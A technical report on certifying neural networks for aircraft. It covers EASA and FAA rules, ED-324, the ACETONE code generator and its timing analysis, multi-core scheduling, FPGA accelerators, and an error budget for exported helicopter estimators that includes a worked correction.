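The FAA has a good point. No one can count the mistakes left in a handwritten program, so DO-178C has to rely heavily on how people wrote and checked it. A team can estimate a network's error rate directly by running it on images it wasn't trained on. But the estimate is only as reliable as the images, and the FAA's own list includes data completeness. To show that the images cover fog, dusk and unfamiliar aircraft types, an applicant has to explain how the team planned and collected them, which is evidence about process. The FAA's list therefore works better as an addition to ED-324 than as a replacement for it.

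### What binds an applicant today

Neither authority has a general, binding rule in force for neural networks in aircraft. An applicant still has to meet the ordinary airworthiness rules and agree with the authority on whatever extra evidence the network needs.

In Europe, the agreement takes the form of a special condition (an extra requirement for a novel feature) or a certification review item (a record of how EASA and the applicant resolve an issue). An EASA text in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which the UK CAA published on its consultation site, shows how such a condition arises. In recent certification projects, applicants proposed embedding a neural network trained by deep learning, and EASA used its own concept paper as the first usable guidance.

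The concept papers are guidance, but EASA builds these conditions from them. The current one, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, dates from March 2024 and is 283 pages long. Its levels describe how much the AI does on its own and are unrelated to DO-178C's Levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with one, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

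Several ED-324 objectives concern exporting a frozen network. The applicant must document every transformation between the training environment and the aircraft, and show that none degrades the model's behaviour. If the processor or development environment later changes, the applicant must analyse which objectives the change affects. Another objective requires numerical limits on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs, which are much harder to provide. EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and no items at Level A or B. These limits closely match those of ED-324.

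In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It extends the paper to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. These additions are of little use to someone certifying a frozen image classifier that assists a pilot.

EASA is preparing binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave the consultation period as three months, but comments closed only in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses in September 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

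A second proposal will apply the general specifications to each area of aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this work, makes adapting existing rules a separate step from the general framework. The rules to be adapted include the one on initial airworthiness, under which EASA certifies new aircraft. The first proposal alone will therefore not be enough for a manufacturer, even after adoption.

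The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it keeps to existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient, and starts with frozen networks in less critical functions. For anything else, the FAA uses issue papers, as it did with Collins. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies, so no general policy on neural networks was open for comment.

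The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a web page on machine learning last updated in July 2024, warns that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", which seems to contradict the roadmap. The preceding sentence is about applications that keep improving a system's performance during its operating life, so the warning fits those systems better than frozen ones. Citing it as an FAA ruling against DO-178C for a frozen network would be a mistake.

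*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. It is the final report of an official research project that ran from 2021 to 2024.

### Has anyone had a network approved?

There is no clear public record that the FAA or EASA has approved a learned component for a certified aircraft, at any level.

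Collins's Recommended Cruise Level is the nearest thing to an approval. The FAA approved an issue paper with a means of compliance for a Level D network, applicable under several of its technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment. This settles what evidence Collins has to provide, but does not by itself authorise a product that contains the network. On the panel Evans describes, Kyle Ford of Collins said that the company had worked with the FAA for more than a year and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself". The function was deliberately modest. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax its requirements for it.

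PilotEye, a more ambitious system from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American manufacturer Avidyne, uses a neural network to detect objects in camera images. Warwick (2024) reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025. There is no public record that PilotEye was certified. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year, but there is no public record of those either.

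An approval of a small advisory function could have gone unnoticed, since such a function can reach the cockpit in a routine avionics update. An approval of PilotEye would have been harder to miss, because its makers had presented it as the first certified cockpit equipment to use machine learning.

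## ACETONE: turning a trained network into C code with a known running time

Under ED-324, the training team hands over an exact description of the frozen network, and a software team turns it into a program. ACETONE, a free code generator from the French aerospace research centre ONERA and its partners Airbus and the University of Toulouse, automates that second step. ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2024), the abstract of Iryna De Albuquerque Silva's doctoral thesis, gives the full name as "Avionics C code generator for Neural Networks". The thesis has four aims: an exact definition of what the network computes, a program that preserves that behaviour and can be traced back to the definition, a predictable running time, and efficient use of the hardware. The last two tend to conflict, because many techniques that make a network faster also make its timing harder to analyse.

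### Why a general runtime is hard to certify

Developers usually run a network through an engine such as TensorFlow, which reads the saved network as data and chooses which routines to call at run time. The engine must handle any network a user might load, so much of the engine's code is unintended functionality for an applicant with a single network.

The engine also requests memory as it runs. *Session des doctorants* (2021), the proceedings of the French real-time systems summer school ETR, notes this problem and includes an early paper by ACETONE's developers. A request for memory can take a variable time, or fail because no free block is large enough. A program that reserves all its memory at compile time has neither problem.

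Pearce and colleagues compared TensorFlow Lite with their plain C code and found the widest gap between the slowest runs on a network with nine connections. TensorFlow Lite, which uses a garbage collector to reclaim unused memory in the background, averaged 0.027 milliseconds but took 15.1 milliseconds at its slowest. The C code took 0.06 milliseconds at its slowest.

Manufacturers often supply the fastest GPU libraries only as compiled code, so the applicant has no source code to review. Open libraries for matrix arithmetic were also written for average speed, and De Albuquerque Silva's thesis considers the available ones incompatible with avionics requirements.

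### From the saved model to C

The worked example in ONERA's *ACETONE* code repository is LeNet-5, a network with about 60,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. It has no obvious use in an aircraft, but it is small enough to follow from start to finish.

A script builds the network in Keras, the part of TensorFlow most developers use, and saves its architecture and weights. A saved Keras model can also contain things used only in training, such as the optimiser's settings and dropout layers, which switch off random neurons. ACETONE needs only the inference model, which consists of the layers, their order, the weights and biases, and the activation functions. ACETONE's developers first chose JSON to store this model because it is plain text and they could define exactly what each entry meant. ACETONE now also reads other formats, including ONNX, a common exchange format.

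Each layer then needs a precise definition, because its name doesn't fully specify what it computes. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image, but the 2021 ETR paper found that training programs start from different corners and pad the edges differently. The thesis therefore defines every type of layer as a mathematical function. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) writes LeNet-5 in NNEF, an open text format with one operation per line. The activation function has its own line so that readers don't overlook it inside the convolution.

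Developers of Aidge, a French platform for embedded AI, reused ACETONE's templates. The to-do list in Eclipse Aidge's *Initial import of AIDGE ACETONE export* records that the resulting convolution code matched neither of the platform's existing C++ versions.

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version of ACETONE generates code. A parser extracts the layers, and ACETONE sorts them so that each one comes after the layers that feed it. The generator then fills in a C template for each layer and writes the results in that order into a single inference function. Every layer writes its output to an array whose size and place in memory are fixed before the program starts.

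For the ReLU layer in the small network with two inputs, the generated code would look roughly like this, leaving out some detail:

```c
static const float weights_1[4] = {1.0f, -1.0f, -1.0f, 2.0f};
static const float biases_1[2]  = {0.5f, 0.0f};
static float output_1[2];

for (int i = 0; i < 2; ++i) {              /* each neuron */
    float sum = biases_1[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 2; ++j)            /* each input */
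        sum += weights_1[2*i + j] * input[j];
    output_1[i] = (sum > 0.0f) ? sum : 0.0f;   /* ReLU */
}
```

A reviewer can match every line to the layer's definition. The outer loop runs once for each row of W and the inner loop once for each column, the four constants are the entries of W listed row by row, and the last assignment is ReLU. The code also fixes the order of the additions, which affects rounding. The values of the weights are the only part that still can't be traced to a requirement.

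In ONERA's example, the developer then compiles the code, runs it on a test input and compares the result with Keras's output. If an applicant relied on ACETONE's generated code without checking it, the generator would need qualification under DO-330.

### Calculating the longest running time

The developers calculate the worst-case execution time with OTAWA, an open analysis tool. OTAWA analyzes the compiled program because the time depends on the processor's instructions. It reconstructs the paths the program could take and uses a model of the processor to find how long the slowest one could last. The developers also supply a separate file listing how often each loop can repeat. These numbers are easy to find for generated network code because each is the size of a layer. In the fragment above, the multiplication runs exactly four times whatever the input. Only the ReLU line has two alternatives,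 and the analysis assumes the slower one.

In 2021 the team tried this on neural networks that imitate parts of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One type has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the other has five layers that shrink from 128 neurons to 16. OTAWA's upper limit on running time was 29.3 million processor cycles for the first type and 136.7 million for the second, which is 4.7 times as high even though the second type has only about twice as many weights. One possible reason is that this early version ran every layer through the same general loops, so the analysis may have had to assume the largest layer each time. The limit would still be valid, but it could be much higher than the real running time.

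A valid limit can also be too long to be useful. Using their own generator, Pearce and colleagues calculated limits of 752 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers and more than 30 seconds with floating-point for LeNet-5 on their 50 MHz processor.

The greater weakness is that OTAWA can calculate a limit on the running time of ACETONE's code only if it has a timing model of the exact processor. It has none for the ARM Cortex-A15, the more powerful processor on which ACETONE's developers run their code. To calculate a limit, they compile for a simpler ARM chip, the LPC2138, and on the Cortex-A15 they measure the running time instead. The limit for the LPC2138 can't guarantee that the code will meet a deadline on the Cortex-A15.

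### How ACETONE compares with Keras2C and uTVM

*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) compares the generator with two alternatives, Keras2C and uTVM. Keras2C is a library that converts Keras models to C, and is unrelated to Pearce and colleagues' generator of the same name. uTVM adapts TVM, a widely used neural network compiler, to small devices without an operating system.

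De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, list the networks used to evaluate ACETONE: ACAS Xu, LeNet, AlexNet (an image classifier) and AudioNet (which processes sound). They consider ACETONE competitive with the other tools in fidelity, predictability, measured speed and memory use, but acknowledge that its convolutional layers were inefficient at first.

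The 2021 figures show how large the difference in speed could be:

| | Early version of ACETONE | Keras2C |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, ACAS Xu network with 50-neuron layers | 0.366 ms | 0.020 ms |
| Average time, ACAS Xu network with shrinking layers | 0.805 ms | 0.032 ms |
| Size of the executable, network with shrinking layers | 160 kB | 679 kB |
| Calculated limit from OTAWA | yes | no |

By these figures, Keras2C was 18 times as fast on one network and 25 times as fast on the other, though the 2021 paper describes it as slightly faster. The team warns that its timing method was unreliable, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Keras2C is less suited to certification because it calls library functions whose loop limits the team didn't know, so OTAWA could not analyse it, and because it needs dynamic memory for large networks.

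ACETONE's developers have since recovered much of the speed by treating a convolution as a matrix multiplication. The program copies each patch of the image into a row of a large matrix, then multiplies that matrix by a matrix of weights. This alone halved the measured running time on average.

In *A predictable SIMD library for GEMM routines*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2024) split the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's cache, a small, fast memory beside the core. They also hand-wrote the vector instructions, which perform several multiplications at once. An optimising compiler could have done some of this work, but it also rearranges the program, which makes it harder for a reviewer to match the object code to the source. With compiler optimisations still switched off, the new routines cut the running time by up to 99% compared with unoptimised code.

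Caches make timing hard to predict because data may or may not be in the cache when the program needs it. The researchers therefore laid out the arrays so that they could calculate how often data would be missing. Their formulas overestimated these misses by about 5% on average, and the layout reduced speed by less than 5%. The formulas cover only the first-level cache. The chip's second-level cache discards data at random, and the researchers left that problem and the full timing analysis for later.

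### Sharing the work between cores

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to multi-core processors. They treat the network as a directed graph in which each layer is a task, labelled with its worst-case execution time. Each arrow represents data passed from one layer to another and is labelled with the time needed to move the data if the two layers run on different cores.

Before it generates any code, ACETONE sets which core runs each layer and in what order. The schedule is therefore the same on every run, and no layer interrupts another. Two cores may compute the same layer if that is quicker than having one wait for the other's result.

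Finding the shortest schedule is hard even for modest graphs. On random graphs with 50 tasks, an exact solver took at least 54 minutes on average and often hit its one-hour limit. A faster method, which duplicates tasks wherever this removes a wait, took at most two minutes, and its schedules were nearly as short as the solver's when there were many cores. The solver still found shorter schedules for few cores, and safety-critical systems rarely use more than four.

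The generated program has a separate inference function for each core. For every direction in which two cores can exchange data, ACETONE adds a shared array and a flag, which is a counter. Suppose core 1 needs a result from core 0:

1. Core 0 waits until the flag shows that core 1 has read the previous data.
2. Core 0 copies its result into the array and adds one to the flag.
3. Core 1, which has been waiting for that value, copies the data into its own memory and adds one again.

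Four cores need 24 of these extra variables, while twenty would need 760.

Extra cores help only if the network has branches that can run at the same time. LeNet-5 has none, so a user who wants to run it on two cores has to split its first layers into two branches beforehand. For the timing tests, the researchers used a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with two modules of four parallel branches each. They calculated limits for the LPC2138 and measured the running time on a Texas Instruments chip with four Cortex-A15 cores:

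| Processor cycles | One core | Four cores | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated limit, whole network | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Calculated limit, parallel part | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured, parallel part | 272 million | 186 million | 31% |

The overall gain is small because two convolutions at the start of the network account for 83% of the calculated limit, and nothing else can run in parallel with them. Each of the four cores computes both convolutions itself, which avoids copying the result between cores. Even if the cores divided the parallel part perfectly, the calculated limit would fall by only about 12%.

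The measured gain of 8% is probably too high, because the parallel part saved 86 million cycles, less than 4% of the total, and the layers outside it took almost the same time in both versions. The measured gain in the parallel part was 31% instead of 46%, which the researchers attribute to cores waiting for permission to overwrite old data.

The calculated limits also leave out memory interference, the delay that cores cause each other when they use the shared memory at the same time. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues cover this only by adding a margin to each limit. Their measurements suggest that a small margin would be too little for some layers. The input layer took 3.4 times as long when all four cores ran it together, and one convolution in the first module took 21% longer. These figures are from the slowest of only about ten runs, so an applicant would need separate evidence for the size of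 the margin.

The method also assumes identical cores with equal access to memory. It supports only feed-forward networks, not recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next.

### Accelerators and DO-254

For large networks, even several cores are often too slow. One option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. FPGAs are already common in aircraft. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) worked with an open FPGA design for matrix multiplication. Daedalean, the company behind PilotEye, has used an accelerator inspired by the same design.

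The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) originally depended on the TVM compiler, which transforms a network so many times that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the original. The TVM project has also abandoned the accelerator. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues therefore wrote a new compiler. It turns each convolution into a matrix multiplication, pads the matrices with zeros, cuts them into 16-by-16 blocks and generates the accelerator's instructions. A reviewer can check the output of each step. The accelerator works with 8-bit integers, so engineers must first convert a network trained with floating-point numbers.

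In simulation, LeNet-5 took 6,358 cycles on the accelerator, or 9.8 microseconds at an assumed 650 MHz. The matrix multiplications took 2,972 of those cycles. The researchers estimate that a modern processor core would need at least 47,552 cycles for them, or 16 times as many. This comparison overstates the accelerator's advantage, because about 45% of its multiplications involve only padding. A processor that skipped the padding could finish the multiplications in about 26,000 cycles, roughly nine times as many as the accelerator.

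An applicant who uses an accelerator of this kind is responsible for a circuit as well as a program. DO-254 then requires a documented design and hardware tests as evidence that the circuit meets its own requirements. An open design helps because engineers can inspect it and try to prove properties of it, which they could not do with a closed commercial accelerator. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues have not yet attempted such a proof.

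The VTA has two descriptions, one for building the circuit on an FPGA and another for simulating it cycle by cycle. The cycle counts come from the simulation, so an applicant would still have to show that they hold for the circuit in the aircraft.

DO-178C still applies to the program on the main processor, which places the data in memory and starts the accelerator. In the LeNet-5 example, that program also has to rearrange the data twice between layers, in steps the researchers configured by hand. The 9.8 microseconds exclude this work and the time to move data in and out of the accelerator, both of which count towards the deadline.

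## Two helicopter estimators: showing that the exported code matches the trained model

An applicant needs stronger evidence than the single-input comparison in ONERA's LeNet-5 example. ED-324 requires semantics preservation, which means the network on the aircraft's computer must match the verified one within stated error limits. An applicant who can show this doesn't have to repeat the whole verification on the aircraft's computer. But the two versions rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

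In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA proposed a way to calculate that limit and tried it on two networks that estimate quantities a helicopter doesn't measure directly. They wanted to avoid two laborious alternatives. One is to repeat every test of the trained network on the target computer. The other is to work out exactly how the training software performs each calculation and copy that, which is slow and only valid for one version of the software.

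### Why a copy gives different answers

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the computer has to round every result in that range to a multiple of 8. The order of the additions then matters:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

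The exact value of the last bracket is −99,999,999. The computer rounds it back to −100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

A neuron with 128 inputs adds 128 products, and training software rarely adds them one after another. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper about a training run that outsiders can audit, gives the example of a GPU that splits a sum across thousands of lanes and combines the parts in a pattern specific to that hardware. The software may also choose between several versions of a routine at run time, depending on the processor. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), the documentation for NVIDIA's library of neural network routines does not guarantee identical bits across GPU architectures for any routine.

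Functions such as the exponential are another source of difference. Programs usually approximate them with polynomials, and two libraries may use different polynomials.

The compiler and processor can also make the exported code's results differ from the trained model's. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates x·y + z and rounds once at the end, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. With separate instructions, the product 5.6088 is rounded to 5.61 and the result is 0.01. With the fused instruction, the result is 0.0088. The fused result is more accurate, but it still deviates from the trained model's if the training software used separate instructions.

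These differences are usually tiny, but they can add up in large networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they are big enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that automatic tools produce for neural networks. An applicant who has proved a property of the trained model therefore can't assume that the proof holds for the C code.

### Four levels of description and the limits of ONNX

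How closely a programmer can reproduce a network depends on how much the model description specifies. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What the description specifies | What it leaves to the programmer or the tools |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formula of each operation | The number format |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result doesn't fit in it | The order of the operations |
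| SL2 | The order of every single addition and multiplication, and the approximation for each function | How the compiler and processor carry them out |
| SL3 | The registers, instructions and rounding rule for each step | Nothing, so the outputs agree bit for bit |

The output of the small network in the first section was 2a + 4b − 1, where a and b are the results of its two neurons. That formula is an SL0 description. An SL1 description would add that all the numbers are 32-bit floating-point. If they were 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127, it would also have to specify whether 127 + 1 stays at 127 or wraps round to −128. An SL2 description would also give the order of the additions, starting from −1, adding 2a and then adding 4b. ACETONE's C code fixes the order in this way.

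The C code alone doesn't reach SL3, because the compiler may still use a fused instruction. Some processors also keep intermediate results with extra digits in registers. If the compiler runs out of registers, the processor rounds a result when moving it to memory. A programmer can force this rounding by marking the variable `volatile`, which makes the program write it to memory every time.

Valot and colleagues described their models in ONNX, the exchange format that ACETONE can read. ONNX represents a network as a graph in which each node names an operator, such as a matrix multiplication, and the file stores the weights as arrays. The file also has to state which set of operator definitions it uses. This matters because the definitions change often. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 operator sets and 217 updates to operators.

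ONNX roughly reaches SL0, although some of its operator definitions lack critical details. It falls short of SL1 because it records the number format but not what should happen when a result is out of range. It is not designed to reach SL2, because its specification deliberately favours no method of execution, so an interpreter, a code generator or a chip can each perform the arithmetic in its own way. Jenn explains in *W03.3 SONNX* that a working group is preparing a stricter profile for safety-related systems.

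An ONNX file alone is therefore not enough for a programmer who must reproduce the trained network exactly. Valot and colleagues address this by adding to the model description the maximum amount by which the implementation may deviate from the trained model.

The tool that exports the network to ONNX can also introduce errors. Valot and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the exported model is equivalent to the original unless the tool is qualified, there is enough in-service experience with it, or someone has reviewed both versions. In their project, they had to modify the exported models because the code generators supported only some of ONNX's operators.

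### The error budget

The method starts from the requirements that the trained model has already passed. Each sets a limit R on some measure of error, such as the average error over the test set. If the trained model's error is below the limit by a margin g, the implementation can add up to g of error and still meet the requirement. The task is to find a deviation ε small enough that the target model's error is always at most R when the trained model's error is at most R − g and the two models' outputs never differ by more than ε.

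Let f(x) be the correct answer for the input x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer and f₂(x) the target model's. For the largest error, the calculation takes one line:

|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₂(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε + E₁

E₁ is the trained model's largest error, and R is the limit on error. The target model meets the requirement if ε + E₁ ≤ R, so the largest permitted deviation from the trained model is ε = R − E₁. The weight estimator's largest error is 0.55 and its limit is 1.0, which leaves about 0.45 for deviation in the implementation. If the trained model's largest error equaled its limit, ε would be zero and the programmer would have to reproduce the model exactly.

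The bias is the average error with its sign, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The target model's bias is the trained model's bias plus the average deviation, and the average deviation can't be larger than ε in either direction. Therefore:

|Bias₂| ≤ |Bias₁| + ε

The permitted deviation is ε = R − |Bias₁|, or about 0.03 − 0.017 = 0.013 for the weight estimator. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the largest error instead of the bias, but this must be a slip, since it would give a negative number here and the published values follow the bias.)

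Valot and colleagues derive similar formulas for other measures and take the smallest ε as the limit for the whole implementation. They also extend the method to classifiers, which choose the class with the highest score. A deviation of up to ε in each score can change the choice only if the two highest scores are within 2ε of each other. Since no simple formula relates ε to accuracy, the team would try several values of ε, calculate the worst accuracy each could cause, and read the acceptable value from the resulting table.

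Object detectors need a similar table, because a small shift can turn a correct detection into a wrong one. A detection usually counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes share more than half of the area they cover together. If the true box is 10 by 10 and the trained model predicts an 8 by 8 box in one corner of it, the overlap is 64%. If the target model moves the opposite corner of the predicted box inwards by 1 in each direction, the box becomes 7 by 7, the overlap falls to 49%, and the detection no longer counts as correct. Valot and colleagues give the formulas for this worst case, but both of their case studies are estimators that output a single number.

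### The weight and load estimators

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews use a cautious estimate that adds up the empty weight, people, fuel and payload. A more accurate estimate could improve terrain warnings and help engineers judge how much life remains in mechanical parts.

The weight estimator is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Its three LSTM layers read a series of measurements, 16 time steps with 20 values each, both forwards and backwards. They are followed by a dense layer, in which every neuron uses all of the layer's inputs. The load estimator, which calculates mechanical loads on the aircraft, is simpler and has three dense layers with ReLU.

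Valot and colleagues tested the trained weight estimator on 4,288 samples and the load estimator on 2,000. One of the measures they used, R², is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the model accounts for, so a perfect model scores 1. The main results and the deviations they permit were:

| Measure | Weight: result | Weight: required | Weight: permitted ε | Load: result | Load: required | Load: permitted ε |
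|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | ≤ 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.033 | ≤ 0.06 | 0.026 |
| Bias (size) | 0.017 | ≤ 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | ≤ 0.03 | 0.029 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | ≤ 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.002 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.088 |
| R² | 0.841 | ≥ 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.821 | ≥ 0.8 | 0.015 |

R² is the strictest requirement for both networks, so the limits are 0.008 for the weight estimator and 0.015 for the load estimator.

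The target computer was an NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems. For the load estimator, the team generated C code with ACETONE and with onnx2c, another open-source generator. Neither supports LSTM layers, so the team rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in SCADE, a modelling tool from Ansys, and used SCADE's own generator. They compiled all the code without optimisation.

They also tested how few digits would be enough by modifying ONNX's standard runtime to calculate in different number formats and running it on an Intel server. In the table below, FP32 means 32-bit floating-point and INT16 means 16-bit integers. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off, which keeps the range but leaves only 8 bits of precision, compared with 11 for FP16.

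| Number format and computer | Weight: largest deviation | Published verdict (limit 0.008) | Load: largest deviation | Published verdict (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, generated C on the T1042 | 0.0000007 | pass | 0.0000007 | pass |
| FP64, server | 0.0000006 | pass | not listed | not listed |
| FP32, server | 0.0000007 | pass | 0.0000003 | pass |
| INT16, server | 0.0004 | pass | 0.002 | pass |
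| INT14, server | 0.002 | pass | 0.01 | fail |
| FP16, server | 0.003 | pass | 0.002 | pass |
| BF16, server | 0.02 | fail | 0.01 | fail |
| INT12, server | 0.02 | fail | 0.03 | fail |
| INT10, server | 0.03 | fail | 0.1 | fail |

All three C programs on the T1042 stayed within about 7×10⁻⁷ of the trained model. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are 6×10⁻⁸ apart, so a deviation of that size is about a dozen steps for an output in that range. Calculating with 64-bit numbers hardly reduced the deviation, which makes sense because the trained model uses 32-bit numbers and a more precise copy can't reproduce its rounding errors.

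Exporting the network as 32-bit code adds almost nothing to its error. The trained weight estimator has an average error of 0.053, about 75,000 times the largest deviation between the exported code and the trained model on the T1042. To improve the weight estimate, an applicant should work on the data and the training.

The shorter INT14 format passed for one network and failed for the other, so a team would need to choose a format for each network. The reduced-precision results come only from the server, so C code in these formats would need its own test on the T1042.

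### A mistake in the budget for R²

The limits of 0.008 and 0.015 both depend on a formula for the mean squared error, and that formula is wrong in general. Write δ for the trained model's error on a sample and e for the target model's deviation from the trained model. The target model's squared error is (δ + e)², so averaging over all samples gives:

MSE₂ = MSE₁ + mean of e² + 2 × mean of e·δ

The mean of e² is at most ε². In the appendix to their paper, Valot and colleagues then take the mean of e·δ to be at most ε times the bias. This bound fails if, for example, two samples have trained-model errors δ of +1 and −1 and deviations e of +ε and −ε. The bias is zero, so the formula allows the mean squared error to rise by at most ε². But the new errors are 1 + ε and −1 − ε, so the mean squared error rises from 1 to (1 + ε)², an increase of 2ε + ε². With ε = 0.1, it reaches 1.21, above the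 formula's limit of 1.01.

The paper's stated assumptions do not exclude this case. For one related measure, the appendix assumes that the average deviation approaches zero as the number of samples grows, but the deviations +ε and −ε satisfy that assumption because they average zero. The formula would hold if the deviations were unrelated to the trained model's errors, which is plausible for ordinary rounding in 32-bit numbers but less so for coarse formats. For example, a network might already underestimate the heaviest helicopters, and a format that cuts off large values would lower those estimates further.

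A bound that always holds uses the mean absolute error (MAE) in place of the bias, because the errors can't cancel out in it:

MSE₂ ≤ MSE₁ + ε² + 2ε × MAE₁

The published figures are enough to recalculate the limit for the weight estimator. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the correct answers, so that variance is about 0.005 / (1 − 0.841) = 0.031. The trained model's R² exceeds the requirement by 0.011, so the mean squared error may rise by 0.011 × 0.031, or about 0.00035. Solving ε² + 2 × 0.053 × ε = 0.00035 for ε gives a limit of about 0.003, less than half the published value.

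With this limit, the 32-bit, 64-bit, INT16 and INT14 versions still pass easily. The published figures are too rounded to show whether FP16 passes, since its largest deviation is also about 0.003.

The same calculation for the load estimator lowers the limit from 0.015 to about 0.0034. FP32, FP16 and INT16 still pass. The published results list BF16 and INT14 as failures with a deviation of 0.01, which is inconsistent with the published limit but consistent with the corrected one.

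The mistake doesn't affect the main result, because the code on the T1042 deviates by less than a four-thousandth of even the corrected limits. The mistake would matter to an applicant who relied on the published formula to justify a less precise number format.

### Deviations outside the test set

Valot and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the deviations only on the test samples. This weakens the method more than it may seem, because staying within ε on those samples shows only that the target model meets its requirements there. The team could have checked this more directly by running the target model on the test set and calculating R² from its outputs.

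The budget becomes useful when a team can show that the deviation also stays below ε on other inputs. If the 4,288 samples were drawn at random from the inputs the helicopter will encounter, and none exceeded the limit, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about one input in 1,400 would exceed it. That is weak evidence for a function that runs on every flight, although the 32-bit code's wide margin makes a large rounding error very unlikely. A programming mistake that affects only unusual inputs is a more realistic worry.

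Testing the trained weight estimator requires flights on which someone knew the helicopter's real weight, but comparing the two programs only requires giving both the same input. The team could therefore generate millions of inputs, including extreme values that are rare in flight data but likely to cause overflow. Valot and colleagues suggest something similar, a special sample of the input space that limits the probability of exceeding ε, or else a mathematical proof of the limit. They also note that EASA's concept paper confines this verification to the test set, and they doubt that this is appropriate for checking an implementation.

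Comparing the code with the model does not require correct answers, so two teams can also divide the work. The data scientists can verify the trained model and put ε in the model description, and the software team can check its code against ε without knowing the requirements or having the labelled data.

### Exact replication in the 2026 version

In 2025 the team considered bit-for-bit replication a very hard constraint and designed the error budget to avoid needing it. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) required bit-for-bit replication in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*. They assumed the weight estimator would be a Level C function, the highest level that ED-324 covers, and used a smaller network with a single bidirectional LSTM layer. The network reads 14 flight parameters at 25 time steps, covering about 12 seconds around takeoff.

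They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler, number format and compiler settings, on the T1042 and on an ARM-based processor from Texas Instruments. Eight matched the trained model exactly on every test sample. Four of those eight use 16-bit integers, so the trained model they match is presumably a 16-bit version. The ninth was a 32-bit build for the T1042 in which the compiler had used fused multiply-add instructions. It also matched after they switched on the compiler's strict option, which prevents the compiler from using those instructions.

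Replacing the network's sigmoid function probably made exact replication easier. An ordinary LSTM multiplies its memory by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much it keeps. It calculates them with the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which requires approximating an exponential. The team used a clamp instead, which returns 0 for anything below 0, 1 for anything above 1, and x itself in between. The clamp needs only comparisons, so no approximated function remains. Because it is a different function from the sigmoid, Valot and colleagues accept that the network may need more training after the change to meet its accuracy requirement.

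They used ONNX only to pass the model from the data scientists to the software team, and did not put the ONNX file on the aircraft. The software team extracted the weights and stored them as plain arrays with a checksum. In their view, ONNX and similar formats make the export more complex and so more prone to error, and are unsuitable for supporting an aircraft over many years.

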